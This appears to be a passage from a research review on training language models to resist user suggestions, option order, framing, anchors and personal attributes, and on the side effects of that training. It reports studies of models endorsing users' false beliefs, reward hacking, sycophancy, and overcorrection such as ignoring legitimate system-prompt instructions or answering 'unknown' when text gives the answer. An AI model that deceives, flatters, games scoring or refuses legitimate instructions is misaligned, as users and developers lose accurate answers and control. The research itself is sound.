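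All four methods made the models more resistant to wrong suggestions. Before training, wrong suggestions overturned 49% of Gemma's right answers and 56% of Llama's. After training, they overturned 9% to 26% of Gemma's and 4% to 35% of Llama's, depending on the method.

Gupta and colleagues wrote down predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them. The prediction that each method would lower helpful-cue following held in every run. Several failures were narrow or came from a single method. The predictions did not cover how the drop in following would compare between correct and wrong cues, so those comparisons are less protected against choices made after seeing the data.

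### Correct and wrong suggestions on the same question

The clearest comparison uses questions that a model answers wrongly on the clean prompt both before and after training. In one run the user suggests the correct answer, and in another the user suggests a wrong option that the model had not chosen. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer before and after training when the suggestion preceded the answer options. The starting rates differ between rows because each trained model gets different questions wrong.

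| Method | Gemma, correct suggestion | Gemma, wrong suggestion | Llama, correct suggestion | Llama, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct and wrong suggestions lost about the same amount of influence. The difference between the two drops never exceeded seven points.

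The untrained models followed correct suggestions only 2 to 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so they mostly followed suggestions without checking them.

Gupta and colleagues also compared how much helpful-cue and harmful-cue following fell across six wordings and four positions in the prompt. They count a method as selective if harmful-cue following falls by at least 5 points and helpful-cue following falls by no more than half as much. Instead, helpful-cue following fell 1.10 to 1.32 times as much as harmful-cue following on Gemma and 1.24 to 1.36 times as much on Llama. Llama's BCT model was the exception, with a ratio of 3.55, because its harmful-cue following fell by only 4 points while its helpful-cue following fell by 15.

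Helpful-cue following started higher and had further to fall, so a ratio above 1 doesn't mean that training singled out correct cues. When the drops are measured as proportions of the starting rates, the ratios are 0.87 to 1.06 on Gemma and, leaving out BCT, 0.84 to 0.90 on Llama.

These ratios are also a weaker test of selectivity than they appear, because helpful-cue following is measured on questions the model gets wrong, where it is usually less sure of its answer. A model that followed every suggestion when unsure and none when sure would get a good ratio without being able to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. The same-question test avoids this problem.

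### Why the fix fades after the answer options

The next table shows how much each method reduced harmful-cue following when the cue came before the question, as in training, and when it came in three other positions. Each cell gives the result for Gemma first and Llama second. A negative number means the trained model followed wrong cues more than the untrained one.

| | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
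|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained following | 49% / 38% | 46% / 40% | 75% / 61% | 88% / 64% |
| Removed by BCT | 95% / 72% | 89% / 46% | 40% / −15% | 18% / −21% |
| Removed by ACT | 92% / 93% | 79% / 70% | 13% / 10% | 9% / 7% |
| Removed by AttCT | 91% / 92% | 78% / 67% | 6% / 7% | 3% / 5% |
| Removed by RMCT | 92% / 97% | 92% / 92% | 54% / 75% | 38% / 62% |

Among suggestions that untrained Llama followed at similar rates, ACT reduced how often the model followed them by 82% when they came before the options and by 17% when they came after. The greater initial strength of late suggestions therefore doesn't explain this difference. Changing the wording of a suggestion had little effect compared with changing its position.

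For ACT, this follows from its loss, which covers only the tokens after the cue. AttCT probably has a similar weakness because it trains mostly on the question's tokens. A suggestion placed after the options can't change those tokens, so the suggestion must act through direct attention from the last token of the prompt, and AttCT barely trains that attention.

BCT has no such restriction, and its weakness comes largely from the training recipe. When Gupta and colleagues spread the training cues over all four positions, as Chua and colleagues originally did, BCT removed 93% of Gemma's following of harmful cues at the end of the prompt. Another version, which computed the loss only on the response, removed 85% even though all its training cues came at the start of the prompt. That version also used a learning rate ten times higher and no general instruction data, so it is unclear which change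 helped.

### Letter preferences and first-token readings

RMCT's results for Gemma at the late positions are mostly misleading because the trained model prefers the letter D. A stricter count treats every wrong answer as cue following and leaves out questions whose correct answer is the model's favourite letter. By that count, RMCT removed 18% of Gemma's harmful-cue following for cues just after the options and 10% for cues at the end, less than BCT's 36% and 14%. For Llama, RMCT still removed 63% and 51%, so that model's resistance to late cues seems real.

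The preference also makes RMCT seem to transfer better to other kinds of cue than it does. Gupta and colleagues adjusted untrained Gemma's letter probabilities until it chose each letter about as often as the RMCT model. This adjustment alone reduced how often it followed the five held-out cues from about 60% to 49%, while RMCT reduced it to 30%. Over a third of RMCT's apparent improvement therefore required no resistance to cues.

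The way a tester reads answers can also distort the results. Checking which letter the model assigns the highest probability as its first token takes less compute than letting it write a reply. But Llama often writes "(B)", and its vocabulary has single tokens that combine the bracket with the letter. A program that looked only for the bare letters disagreed with the written answer on 7% of prompts before BCT and 20% after. This made BCT appear to make Llama follow held-out cues more often, though on average it did not. Training can change how a model formats its answers, so a method of reading them that works before training may fail afterwards.

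Some prompts include worked examples before the real question, and both models often answered every example in turn. If a program takes the first letter in the response as the model's answer, it records the answer to an example instead. Correcting this error lowered the measured average rate at which untrained Gemma followed held-out cues by five points.

### The attention heads that carry cues

Gupta and colleagues examined what training changes inside the models by using a small set of attention heads they had identified earlier. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied how a cue reaches the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. *Reader* heads usually attend most to the letter of the cued option. *Writer* heads attend mostly to other tokens but carry much of the cue's effect on the answer.

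These heads were tested with activation patching at the last token, on questions where a cue had changed the model's answer from right to wrong. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, patching eight such heads restored 69% to 92% of the right answers across four kinds of cue, while patching eight random heads restored at most 8%.

The heads exist before a model becomes an assistant. Most models with only pre-training followed cues in plain text, and fine-tuning one of them on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues made it follow cues in chat format too. However, the circuit plays only a modest role in sycophancy outside multiple-choice questions, so it does not fully explain deference.

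Consistency training leaves this circuit working. Gupta and colleagues patched the same heads after training and corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused. Before training, patching corrected 82% of errors in Gemma and 65% in Llama. Patching random heads corrected at most 12%.

This test only covers errors that training failed to fix. To locate the fix itself, another test copied the trained model's attention weights into the untrained model, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the fixes, while copying the block after it reproduced at most 8%. On the questions these methods fixed in Gemma, the early reader heads also attended about a fifth less to the cue. Both findings suggest that less of the cue reaches the circuit after training. A correct suggestion takes the same route as a wrong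 one, so training would weaken it too.

An intact circuit might allow cue following to return during later training. After 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, cue following rose in every trained model, but it also rose in the untrained models, from 49% to 59% in Gemma. Once the researchers subtracted that general rise, no method on Gemma had clearly lost any of its improvement.

### Attempts to make the fix selective

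Gupta and colleagues then changed BCT's targets. One variant, Bayes-BCT, assumes that the user is right with probability $r$ and draws the target from

$$p_0(a \mid q)\,L(h \mid a), \qquad L(h \mid a) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the cue names } a,\\ (1-r)/(K-1) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

rescaled to add up to 1. Here $p_0$ is the untrained model's distribution over answers $a$ to the clean question $q$, $h$ is the hint and $K$ is the number of options.

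Suppose the model assigns 60% probability to platinum, 30% to tungsten, and 5% each to iron and titanium. With $r = 0.8$, the target probability of tungsten is 84% if the user suggests it, while that of iron is only 39% if the user suggests iron. Training on this target therefore teaches the model to follow suggestions to which it already gave substantial probability. The target also assumes a far more reliable user than the one in the training data, who was right 20% of the time.

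The other variant, gold-gated BCT, uses the answer key. It keeps the model's own answer as the target when that answer is right, replaces a wrong answer when the cue is correct, and discards the remaining examples. The table gives the results for Gemma, with drops in percentage points.

| Version of BCT | Helpful drop | Harmful drop | Ratio | Harmful following removed, front | Harmful following removed, end |
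|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38 | 30 | 1.26 | 95% | 18% |
| Bayes-BCT, $r = 0.5$ | 31 | 23 | 1.32 | 94% | 11% |
| Bayes-BCT, $r = 0.8$ | 28 | 19 | 1.45 | 87% | 8% |
| Gold-gated | 24 | 23 | 1.06 | 84% | 4% |
| Varied cue positions | 67 | 53 | 1.25 | 90% | 93% |
| Loss on response only | 65 | 57 | 1.15 | 98% | 85% |

Both new targets preserved more helpful-cue following, but only by weakening the whole fix. On Llama, neither clearly reduced harmful-cue following at all.

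The gold-gated result is more surprising. In its training data, the cue was right every time the model's own answer had been wrong, so the model could have learned to follow the user when unsure. The same-question test shows a slight sign of this. The trained Gemma followed 21% of correct suggestions and 11% of wrong ones, down from 61% and 58% before training. Dropping examples also changed the mix of cues. Based on the reported counts, about a third of the remaining cues were correct, which for four-option questions mildly rewards following the cue whether or not the model knows the answer.

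Varying the cue's position during training made the fix work at more positions, but the fix still did not distinguish correct cues from incorrect ones. On Llama, varying the position also nearly halved the effect for cues at the front of the prompt, from 72% to 38%. Gemma's accuracy on clean prompts fell from 45% to 37%, but it fell just as far in a control model trained without any cues, so the cues were probably not responsible.

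### Whether losing a correct hint is a fault

All four methods have objectives that reward ignoring the cue, so we should expect them to weaken the model's response to correct suggestions too. Whether this weakening counts as damage depends on the standard for judging an update.

By the outcome standard, it depends on how often users are right. Let $u$ be the share of suggestions that are correct, $a$ the model's accuracy on clean prompts, $c$ its helpful-cue following and $k$ its harmful-cue following. If users are equally reliable on questions the model knows and questions it doesn't, and a correct suggestion never spoils a right answer, suggestions change accuracy by

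$$u(1-a)c - (1-u)ak.$$

This is zero when

$$u = \frac{ak}{ak + (1-a)c}.$$

For untrained Gemma, $a$ is about 0.45 and $k$ about 0.65, and the reported drops imply that $c$ is about 0.8. With these values, following users' suggestions breaks even when users are right about 40% of the time. Above that rate, following them makes the model more accurate, and training against cues loses some of that gain.

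Consistency training reduces $c$ and $k$ by roughly the same proportion, so the common factor cancels and the break-even point stays about the same. The training shrinks both the benefit of following reliable users and the harm of following unreliable ones, but does not change which users are worth following. Real users are probably right less often on questions that the model finds hard, which would raise the break-even point.

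By the support standard, most of the suggestions' lost influence is not a problem, because they came without reasons and, in the training data, were right slightly less often than a random guess among four options. Correct and wrong suggestions are worded the same way, so a model can't be selective in Gupta and colleagues' sense on a question it knows nothing about. However, if users do better than chance, an unsure model should give their suggestions some weight, and consistency training doesn't teach it to do so.

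The more serious risk is that training also weakens the response to real evidence. The experiment did not test this directly. Its closest test was a held-out cue that argues for a wrong option. BCT made the models follow these arguments more often. Among questions they had initially answered correctly, the rate rose from 74% to 82% in Gemma and from 51% to 74% in Llama. The other three methods lowered the rate, but the experiment included no sound arguments for comparison, so the drop could reflect better judgement or just less responsiveness to arguments.

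A better experiment would take the same trained models and, on questions they get wrong, add either a bare correct guess or a note that establishes the answer, such as the table of melting points. If training had reduced only the guess's influence, it would be selective by the support standard. If it had also reduced the note's influence, it would have made the models less responsive to evidence. The note should be tested both before and after the options, since a model might use evidence in one position but ignore it in the other. A further condition could state how reliable the source is.

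### Larger reasoning models

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) reports a similar loss in two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Most of the training prompts told the model to please the user, who then stated a false belief. As in BCT, the target was the model's own response to the bare question, including its reasoning. Deceptive answers, mostly endorsements of the user's false belief, fell from 66.6% to 0.7% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in R1. But agreement with users who were right also fell, from 91.5% to 76.3% in QwQ and from 88.9% to 50.0% in R1.

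The training had a worse side effect, which Tang and Khanna call *context blindness*. Each trained model kept only two of the 30 secrets it was asked to keep, whereas the two models had kept 27 and 28 before training. QwQ's compliance with harmless instructions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) fell from 94% to 75%, and R1's from 82% to 55%. Scores on standard mathematics and knowledge tests barely changed, so those tests alone would not have revealed the damage. Context blindness is a fault by either standard, because these instructions were legitimate.

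To prevent it, Tang and Khanna began each target's reasoning with a short passage that acknowledges the pressure and declines to give in. They also mixed in harmless system-prompt tasks. This method, PACT, kept deception below 3% and brought secret-keeping and compliance back to about their original levels. Agreement with correct users stayed low, at 77.0% for QwQ and 52.8% for R1. The trained models nearly always mentioned the user in their reasoning, so they were not overlooking the suggestion.

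Most of the remaining loss was on questions the models could not answer alone. On these questions, QwQ's acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 82% to 30%, and its acceptance of false ones from 58% to 4%. R1's rates fell from 81% to 25% and from 45% to 2%. Tang and Khanna describe correct and false suggestions as indistinguishable to the models on these questions, but in their own results, before training, QwQ accepted correct suggestions 24 points more often than false ones, and R1 36 points more often. These gaps are much larger than in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. Chance may account for some of the difference, since a model that misses a question once may get it right on another attempt. Still, QwQ and R1 were probably checking some of the suggestions, and they kept part of that ability after training.

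On questions R1 could already answer, its agreement with correct users fell from 96% to 77% after training. The drop may reflect contrarianism. It can't be a refusal to defer, because the model could answer these questions without the user's help. Confirming contrarianism would require measuring the trained model's clean-prompt accuracy on the same questions. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

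### When the clean behaviour is already bad

The runs in which ACT and BCT made sycophantic models more sycophantic were part of a larger experiment. Africa and Mani applied seven consistency methods to 108 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, each trained to misbehave in one of four ways. Besides ACT and BCT, they tested five methods that use the model itself to generate new training answers, for example by keeping its most confident answer or asking it to revise a draft.

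The outcome depended on the fault. The table shows the average change in the rate of bad behaviour for ACT and BCT, in percentage points, and the number of runs, out of 20, in which the rate fell.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 (20 of 20) | −48.5 (19 of 20) |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misconduct after training on narrow bad advice) | −17.2 (19 of 20) | −17.5 (19 of 20) |
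| Spurious correlation (relying on an irrelevant word) | +9.5 (6 of 20) | −13.2 (14 of 20) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (2 of 20) | +10.0 (7 of 20) |

Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, while reward hacking fell in 63%.

Training a model to respond to cued prompts as it does to clean ones moves its fault rate on cued prompts towards its rate on clean ones. In an ordinary model the clean rate is lower, so the training reduces the fault. But if the fault appears in 80% of clean replies and 60% of cued ones, the same training raises the cued rate.

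This explanation fits the sycophancy result only loosely. The clean prompts in that experiment were greatest-common-divisor problems alone, with no answer from the user for the model to confirm. Africa and Mani report that sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, and copying that pattern may have been enough to strengthen the sycophancy.

One suggested explanation is that consistency training reinforces stable behaviour and suppresses erratic behaviour. Sycophantic replies were very similar to one another, whereas reward hacks varied widely. In methods that choose among several answers, the selection itself may also contribute. If 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the selection rule always prefers those, picking the best of three yields a sycophantic answer 66% of the time ($1 - 0.7^3$). In practice, the selection scores bore little relation to misbehaviour,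 so selection explains few of the effects. Yet most of the selection methods increased sycophancy, while training on a single unselected answer did not, so the mechanism remains unsettled.

Some of the large falls in reward hacking may reflect damage to the models, since a badly damaged model would be worse at exploiting a scoring flaw. After ACT and BCT, the models averaged only 28% and 26% on the four-option MMLU exam, close to guessing, compared with about 52% after the other methods. The averages reported for individual models don't fit these figures well, so the size of the loss is uncertain. It is also unclear whether the benefit extends to larger models. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by 23 points on average, though these runs used only the five answer-generating methods.

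## Option order, framing, anchors and personal attributes

Some cues can't be removed to make the clean prompt that BCT needs. Answer options must appear in some order, a treatment's results must appear as a survival rate or a death rate, and a patient in a case report has an age and a sex. For these cues, a developer can only compare versions of the prompt with one another, such as the same options in two orders or the same case with a man and with a woman. If the difference is irrelevant, the model should give both versions the same answer. When it doesn't, the comparison alone can't show which answer to keep.

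### Option order

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the right answer to every MMLU question in position A, then B, C and D, and measured accuracy each time. The table shows the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

| Model | Answering directly | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
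| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The gap can be much larger outside English. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points even with step-by-step prompting.

A model can pick each letter almost equally often and still change its choices when the options are reordered. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows that when every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness in how often a model picks each letter equals the share of questions on which its choice changes with the order, multiplied by how strongly it favours particular letters on those questions. The unevenness is 4 points for a model that changes its choice on 40% of questions with a 10-point lean towards particular letters, and also for one that changes its choice on 10% of questions with a 40-point lean.

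Order probably matters more when the options are close in quality. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between two candidates in both orders. The choice depended on the order in 30% of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B.

The obvious remedy is to ask in several orders and combine the answers. Suppose a judge model prefers response X with probability 0.9 when X comes first and 0.3 when X comes second. If X's merits contribute $c$ to the log-odds and the first position contributes $b$, then

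$$c + b = \log\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 2.20, \qquad c - b = \log\frac{0.3}{0.7} = -0.85,$$

which gives $c = 0.67$ and $b = 1.52$. Without the position effect, the judge would prefer X about 66% of the time. PriDe, a method that *Bits or permutations?* describes, avoids most of the extra queries. It estimates the model's preference for each letter from a few reordered questions, then subtracts that preference on the rest. This works only as far as the preference stays the same from question to question.

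The combined answer could also replace the clean response as a training target. BCT and Epistemic Independence Training both left order bias about as strong as before, but neither trained on reordered options, so their results are weak evidence about whether training on the combined answer would work.

Rewarding the model only for making the same choice in both orders would be riskier. If it picks X with probability $p$ in each order, its two choices agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.5 when $p = 0.5$ and 1 when $p$ is 0 or 1. An undecided model can therefore increase its reward by committing to either response. It could also get full reward by always picking the longer one. Fixing the target at the model's average choice probabilities over the two orders, measured before this training, prevents both problems. But like BCT, it preserves the model's mistakes. Only an answer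 key or some other outside check can correct those.

Reward models, which score responses during training, can also have an order bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found one in every reward model it tested, usually towards the first answer listed. Removing the internal direction that encodes position reduced the bias in several models but did not eliminate it. A developer who uses a biased reward model to train against order effects may therefore reintroduce some of them.

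### Equivalent and unequal framings

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same fact lead to different choices. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives the example of a model that prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". A developer can pair the two wordings and train the model to make the same choice for both.

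Training only on such pairs could teach the model to ignore wording altogether. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon has the better record, since 89% of their patients survive, although the second figure sounds better. A model has to convert the figures to compare them, and one that had learned to treat "mortality" and "success" as interchangeable would get it wrong. The training data should therefore also include pairs in which the figures really differ and the choice should change.

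Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models on eight cognitive biases, including framing and anchoring, and the average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. The score counts answers that fit the bias, so it doesn't measure how much a cue changed the answers. In one scenario, choosing a certain 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average counts as bias, although a cautious person might reasonably do so.

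### Training for political consistency

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares how a model treats matched subjects from opposing sides, such as socialism and capitalism, when a user asks it to argue for or against each. A model may criticise one at length but hedge its criticism of the other. The paper uses matched subjects because a developer can't make a political topic neutral by deleting a sentence from the prompt.

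Their method, Political Consistency Training, rewards responses midway between two political extremes. For each training topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning response. A judge model then places the trained model's response on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the reward is highest at 3. This reward is multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a balanced refusal gets no reward. On a separate set of prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness.

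Reinforcement learning with about 500 prompts of each kind raised Qwen3-14B's score for even-handed rhetoric from 20.9% to 61.5%, above the 47.4% of the best frontier model tested. Its "helpfulness consistency" rose from 51.6% to 95.1%, but this measure is the average helpfulness of the responses and doesn't compare the two sides. On a separate benchmark that checks whether a model helps both sides equally, its score rose from 82% to 98%. GPT-5.5, which was not the judge used in training, scored the two main measures.

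Phan and colleagues warn that training only for balance pushes the model towards hedging on everything, while training only for helpfulness pushes it towards adopting whatever stance the prompt requests.

The midpoint has weaknesses as a training target. If Gemini's left-leaning responses are milder than its right-leaning ones, the midpoint moves to the right, and so does the trained model. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus position. In a factual dispute where the evidence favours one side, a model halfway between the two sides would be wrong.

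They suggest treating sycophancy the same way, where a model told to be sycophantic writes one extreme and a model told to be contrarian writes the other. This has the same flaw. If the user correctly says that tungsten has the highest melting point of any metal, the sycophantic response is right and the contrarian one is wrong, so a response halfway between would express doubt about a fact.

### Anchors and the anchoring index

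An anchor is a number that pulls an estimate towards itself. Psychologists measure its strength with the *anchoring index*:

$$\frac{\text{median answer with the high anchor} - \text{median answer with the low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}.$$

If anchors of 100 and 300 produce median answers of 150 and 250, the index is $100/200 = 0.5$. An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and 1 means the answers move as far as the anchors do. A negative index would mean the answers move in the opposite direction from the anchors, as a contrarian model's would.

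In the classic experiment, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then for their best guess. The median guess was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65, which gives an index of 0.36. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) put similar questions about other regions to six small, older models, using different pairs of anchors that were also 55 points apart. He calculated the average answer from the probabilities each model gave to every percentage from 0 to 100, rather than sampling answers. Most shifts were towards the anchor, but their size varied widely between models.

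A developer can make a clean version of an anchored prompt by deleting the number, which isn't possible with option order. The model's answer to the clean prompt is a better training target than the average of its answers under two anchors, because the average keeps any bias the anchors share. Suppose a model answers 200 without an anchor, and any anchor moves its answer halfway towards the anchor's value. Anchors of 100 and 300 give answers of 150 and 250, which average 200, but anchors of 300 and 500 give 250 and 350, which average 300.

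Testing a model with a clean prompt measures its bias in only one context. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) added a neutral earlier message from the user, and measured bias rose in seven of eight models. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 0.35 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anchoring hardly changed, so the problem seems smaller for anchors than for other biases. The measure ignores the direction of each effect, so some of the rise could be random variation in the answers.

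How far the anchoring index should fall depends on where the anchor came from. A number from a spun wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so the index should fall to zero. It should stay above zero for a seller's asking price, because sellers usually know something about what their house is worth.

Suppose the model's own estimate of a house's value has a typical error of 40 (in thousands of dollars) and the asking price has a typical error of 80. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the best estimate gives the asking price a weight of

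$$\frac{40^2}{40^2 + 80^2} = 0.2.$$

Asking prices of 100 and 300 should then move the estimate by 40, so the warranted index is 0.2. If the model's actual index is 0.5, training should reduce it by 0.3. Reducing it to zero would make the model ignore useful evidence. If sellers usually ask 10 too much, the model should subtract 10 from the price first, but the warranted index stays the same.

Some benchmarks use numbers less arbitrary than one from a spun wheel. In an example from Itzhak and colleagues, the prompt asks "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" before asking for the allocation. A reader could reasonably take 74% as a hint about what the person asking considers normal. Training a model to ignore every such number would remove some justified updating along with the anchoring.

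*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, and remain susceptible when they are accurate but unsure. An unsure model should give more weight to an informative number, but being swayed by an arbitrary one is a weakness. So a drop in anchoring after training may only mean that the model has become more confident.

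*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found anchoring on 22% to 61% of questions, depending on the model. None of the remedies tested removed the effect.

### Steering, and where the biases come from

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce such biases by steering Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. For each of four families of bias, they wrote one piece of guidance that encourages the habit and one that discourages it. The average difference between the activations under the two gives a direction, $v$. They then subtracted a multiple of it from the activations $h$:

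$$h' = h - \alpha v.$$

Steering lowered the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama lost less than one point on average across 25 capability benchmarks. Qwen lost 19.0 points when steered against judgement biases, the family that includes anchoring, and 10.8 when steered against biases such as order effects in comparisons. The reductions may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers searched 93 combinations of layer and strength for each model with only 100 test items per family.

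A larger doubt comes from the controls, where random directions also reduced bias and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction taken from one family worked about as well on another. Huang and colleagues conclude that the learned directions capture something the biases share. But disturbing the activations might simply weaken the influence of many prompt details, including useful ones.

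The guidance for judgement biases gives some reason to worry about overcorrection. The discouraging version tells the model that earlier examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance, but they often do. Ignoring how common an outcome has been is itself a well-known bias in the same family. One could test for overcorrection by giving the steered model a random number from a spun wheel in one prompt and an asking price in another, then checking whether steering reduces the influence of both equally.

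Whether fine-tuning can remove these biases depends partly on where they come from. Itzhak and colleagues took two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. They scored the resulting models on 32 biases and tested whether models with similar scores shared a pre-trained model or an instruction dataset. A clustering score that can range from −1 to 1 was 0.104 for groups based on the pre-trained model, 0.028 for groups based on instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups.

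Pre-training therefore matters more, but 0.104 is still a weak grouping. The biases often become visible only after fine-tuning. For example, OLMo's tendency to judge an invalid argument by whether its conclusion is believable rose from 0.00 to 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. Neither dataset was meant to reduce bias, so the experiment shows that ordinary instruction data don't erase the differences between pre-trained models, but not that targeted training would fail.

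### When personal attributes matter

A patient's sex should not affect a model's answer about whether a deep cut needs stitches, but it should affect the answer about a starting dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends starting at 5 mg for women and 5 or 10 mg for men, because women clear the drug more slowly. A model that gives everyone the same dose is invariant to the patient's sex but ignores a relevant fact.

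Tests of whether a model ignores a personal attribute need cases in which that attribute is irrelevant. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) checks whether clinical reasoning stays stable when only a patient's pronouns change, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adds descriptions of race and sex to otherwise identical cases. A question about zolpidem dosing would not suit such a test, because the recommended starting dose differs by sex and a model that correctly changed its answer would be marked as biased.

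*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. A model should distinguish between two groups in half of the questions and treat them alike in the other half. Some questions are factual, such as whether US law allows a synagogue to restrict its search for a director by religion. Others depend on values, such as which occupations should try to recruit more people from a given group.

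*Difference awareness* is the share of cases in the first half where the model picks the right group. *Contextual awareness* is the number of those right picks divided by the sum of the right picks and the cases where the model singles out a group when it should not. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the right one when there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but 0.5 on contextual awareness.

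Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, which scored at least 0.95 on standard fairness tests, seldom exceeded 0.75 on either difference awareness or contextual awareness. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered whether women were overrepresented in an occupation would, when told to avoid bias, switch to saying that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

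Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, tested a short debiasing phrase on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different groups. The context settles the answer to some questions and leaves others open, in which case the right response is "unknown". The figures below are the percentages of right answers before and after the researchers added the phrase.

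| Model | Context leaves the answer open | Context settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35.9 → 90.0 | 77.3 → 17.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.6 → 93.2 | 89.1 → 52.7 |

The models mostly answered "unknown" more often, even when the text stated the answer. They had learned nothing about when a stereotype was misleading. Mistral's bias score on questions the text answers still improved, because the benchmark leaves every "unknown" out of that score. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports the same pattern for debiasing prompts in Llama models.

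All this evidence comes from prompting, mostly of older models, so it shows how easily models overcorrect but not how training affects them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They had ten models decide whether a group difference mattered before answering. Across four of the value-based benchmarks, this gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 model-benchmark combinations. Correcting a wrong first decision did not always improve the final answer, so deciding first is not a complete remedy.

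*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* puts the same decision into the training data. The researchers built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. They apply the consistency objective only where it should not. Matching the responses word for word would punish harmless changes such as "she" for "he", so they match the average score that a reward model gives to each version's responses. If those averages are $\mu$ and $\mu'$, the loss is

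$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2.$$

A reward model may score the same advice differently for a man and a woman. The final version of the method therefore swaps the gendered words in one set of responses and scores both sets under the same prompt.

The researchers report smaller differences between groups on pairs where the attribute is irrelevant, while the models still adapt their answers where it is relevant. This is more encouraging than the prompting results, plausibly because the labels keep the training from penalising warranted differences. But equal average scores don't guarantee equal advice, since two different recommendations can earn the same reward. The loss also falls if the better-served group's answers get worse, so the method relies on its ordinary quality reward to prevent that.

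## Why training against deference can also weaken updating

Most experiments that train models to resist cues don't test whether the trained model still responds to good evidence, and there is reason to think it may not. Shapira and colleagues claim that following a user's guess is one case of *in-context updating*, their name for the general process by which models revise answers based on the prompt. If they are right, training that weakens the whole process would make a model less sycophantic but also less responsive to good evidence.

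The usual alternative explanation is that models agree with users because training rewarded them for winning approval. If so, a developer might be able to remove that habit without changing how models respond to evidence.

### Who makes the claim and who sees the answer

Experts and reference works sway frontier models more than users do. Shapira and colleagues also tested prompts in which such a source and the user disagreed. In one, a university professor endorsed one wrong option and the user endorsed another. When the models changed their answer, they chose the more trustworthy source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. If seeking the user's approval were the main cause, we would expect them to choose the user's option more often.

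Telling the models that the user would not see the answer also made little difference. The models might have ignored this information, so the researchers added a side task in which the best choice depended on whether the user received the reply, and checked that the models took this into account.

This is good evidence against the view that the model flatters strategically, agreeing only when the user is watching. It is weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing learned from training on approval, since such a habit can persist when there is nobody to please. General updating also doesn't obviously explain why the user influenced the model somewhat more than a neutral third party did.

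### Resistance to users and resistance to sources

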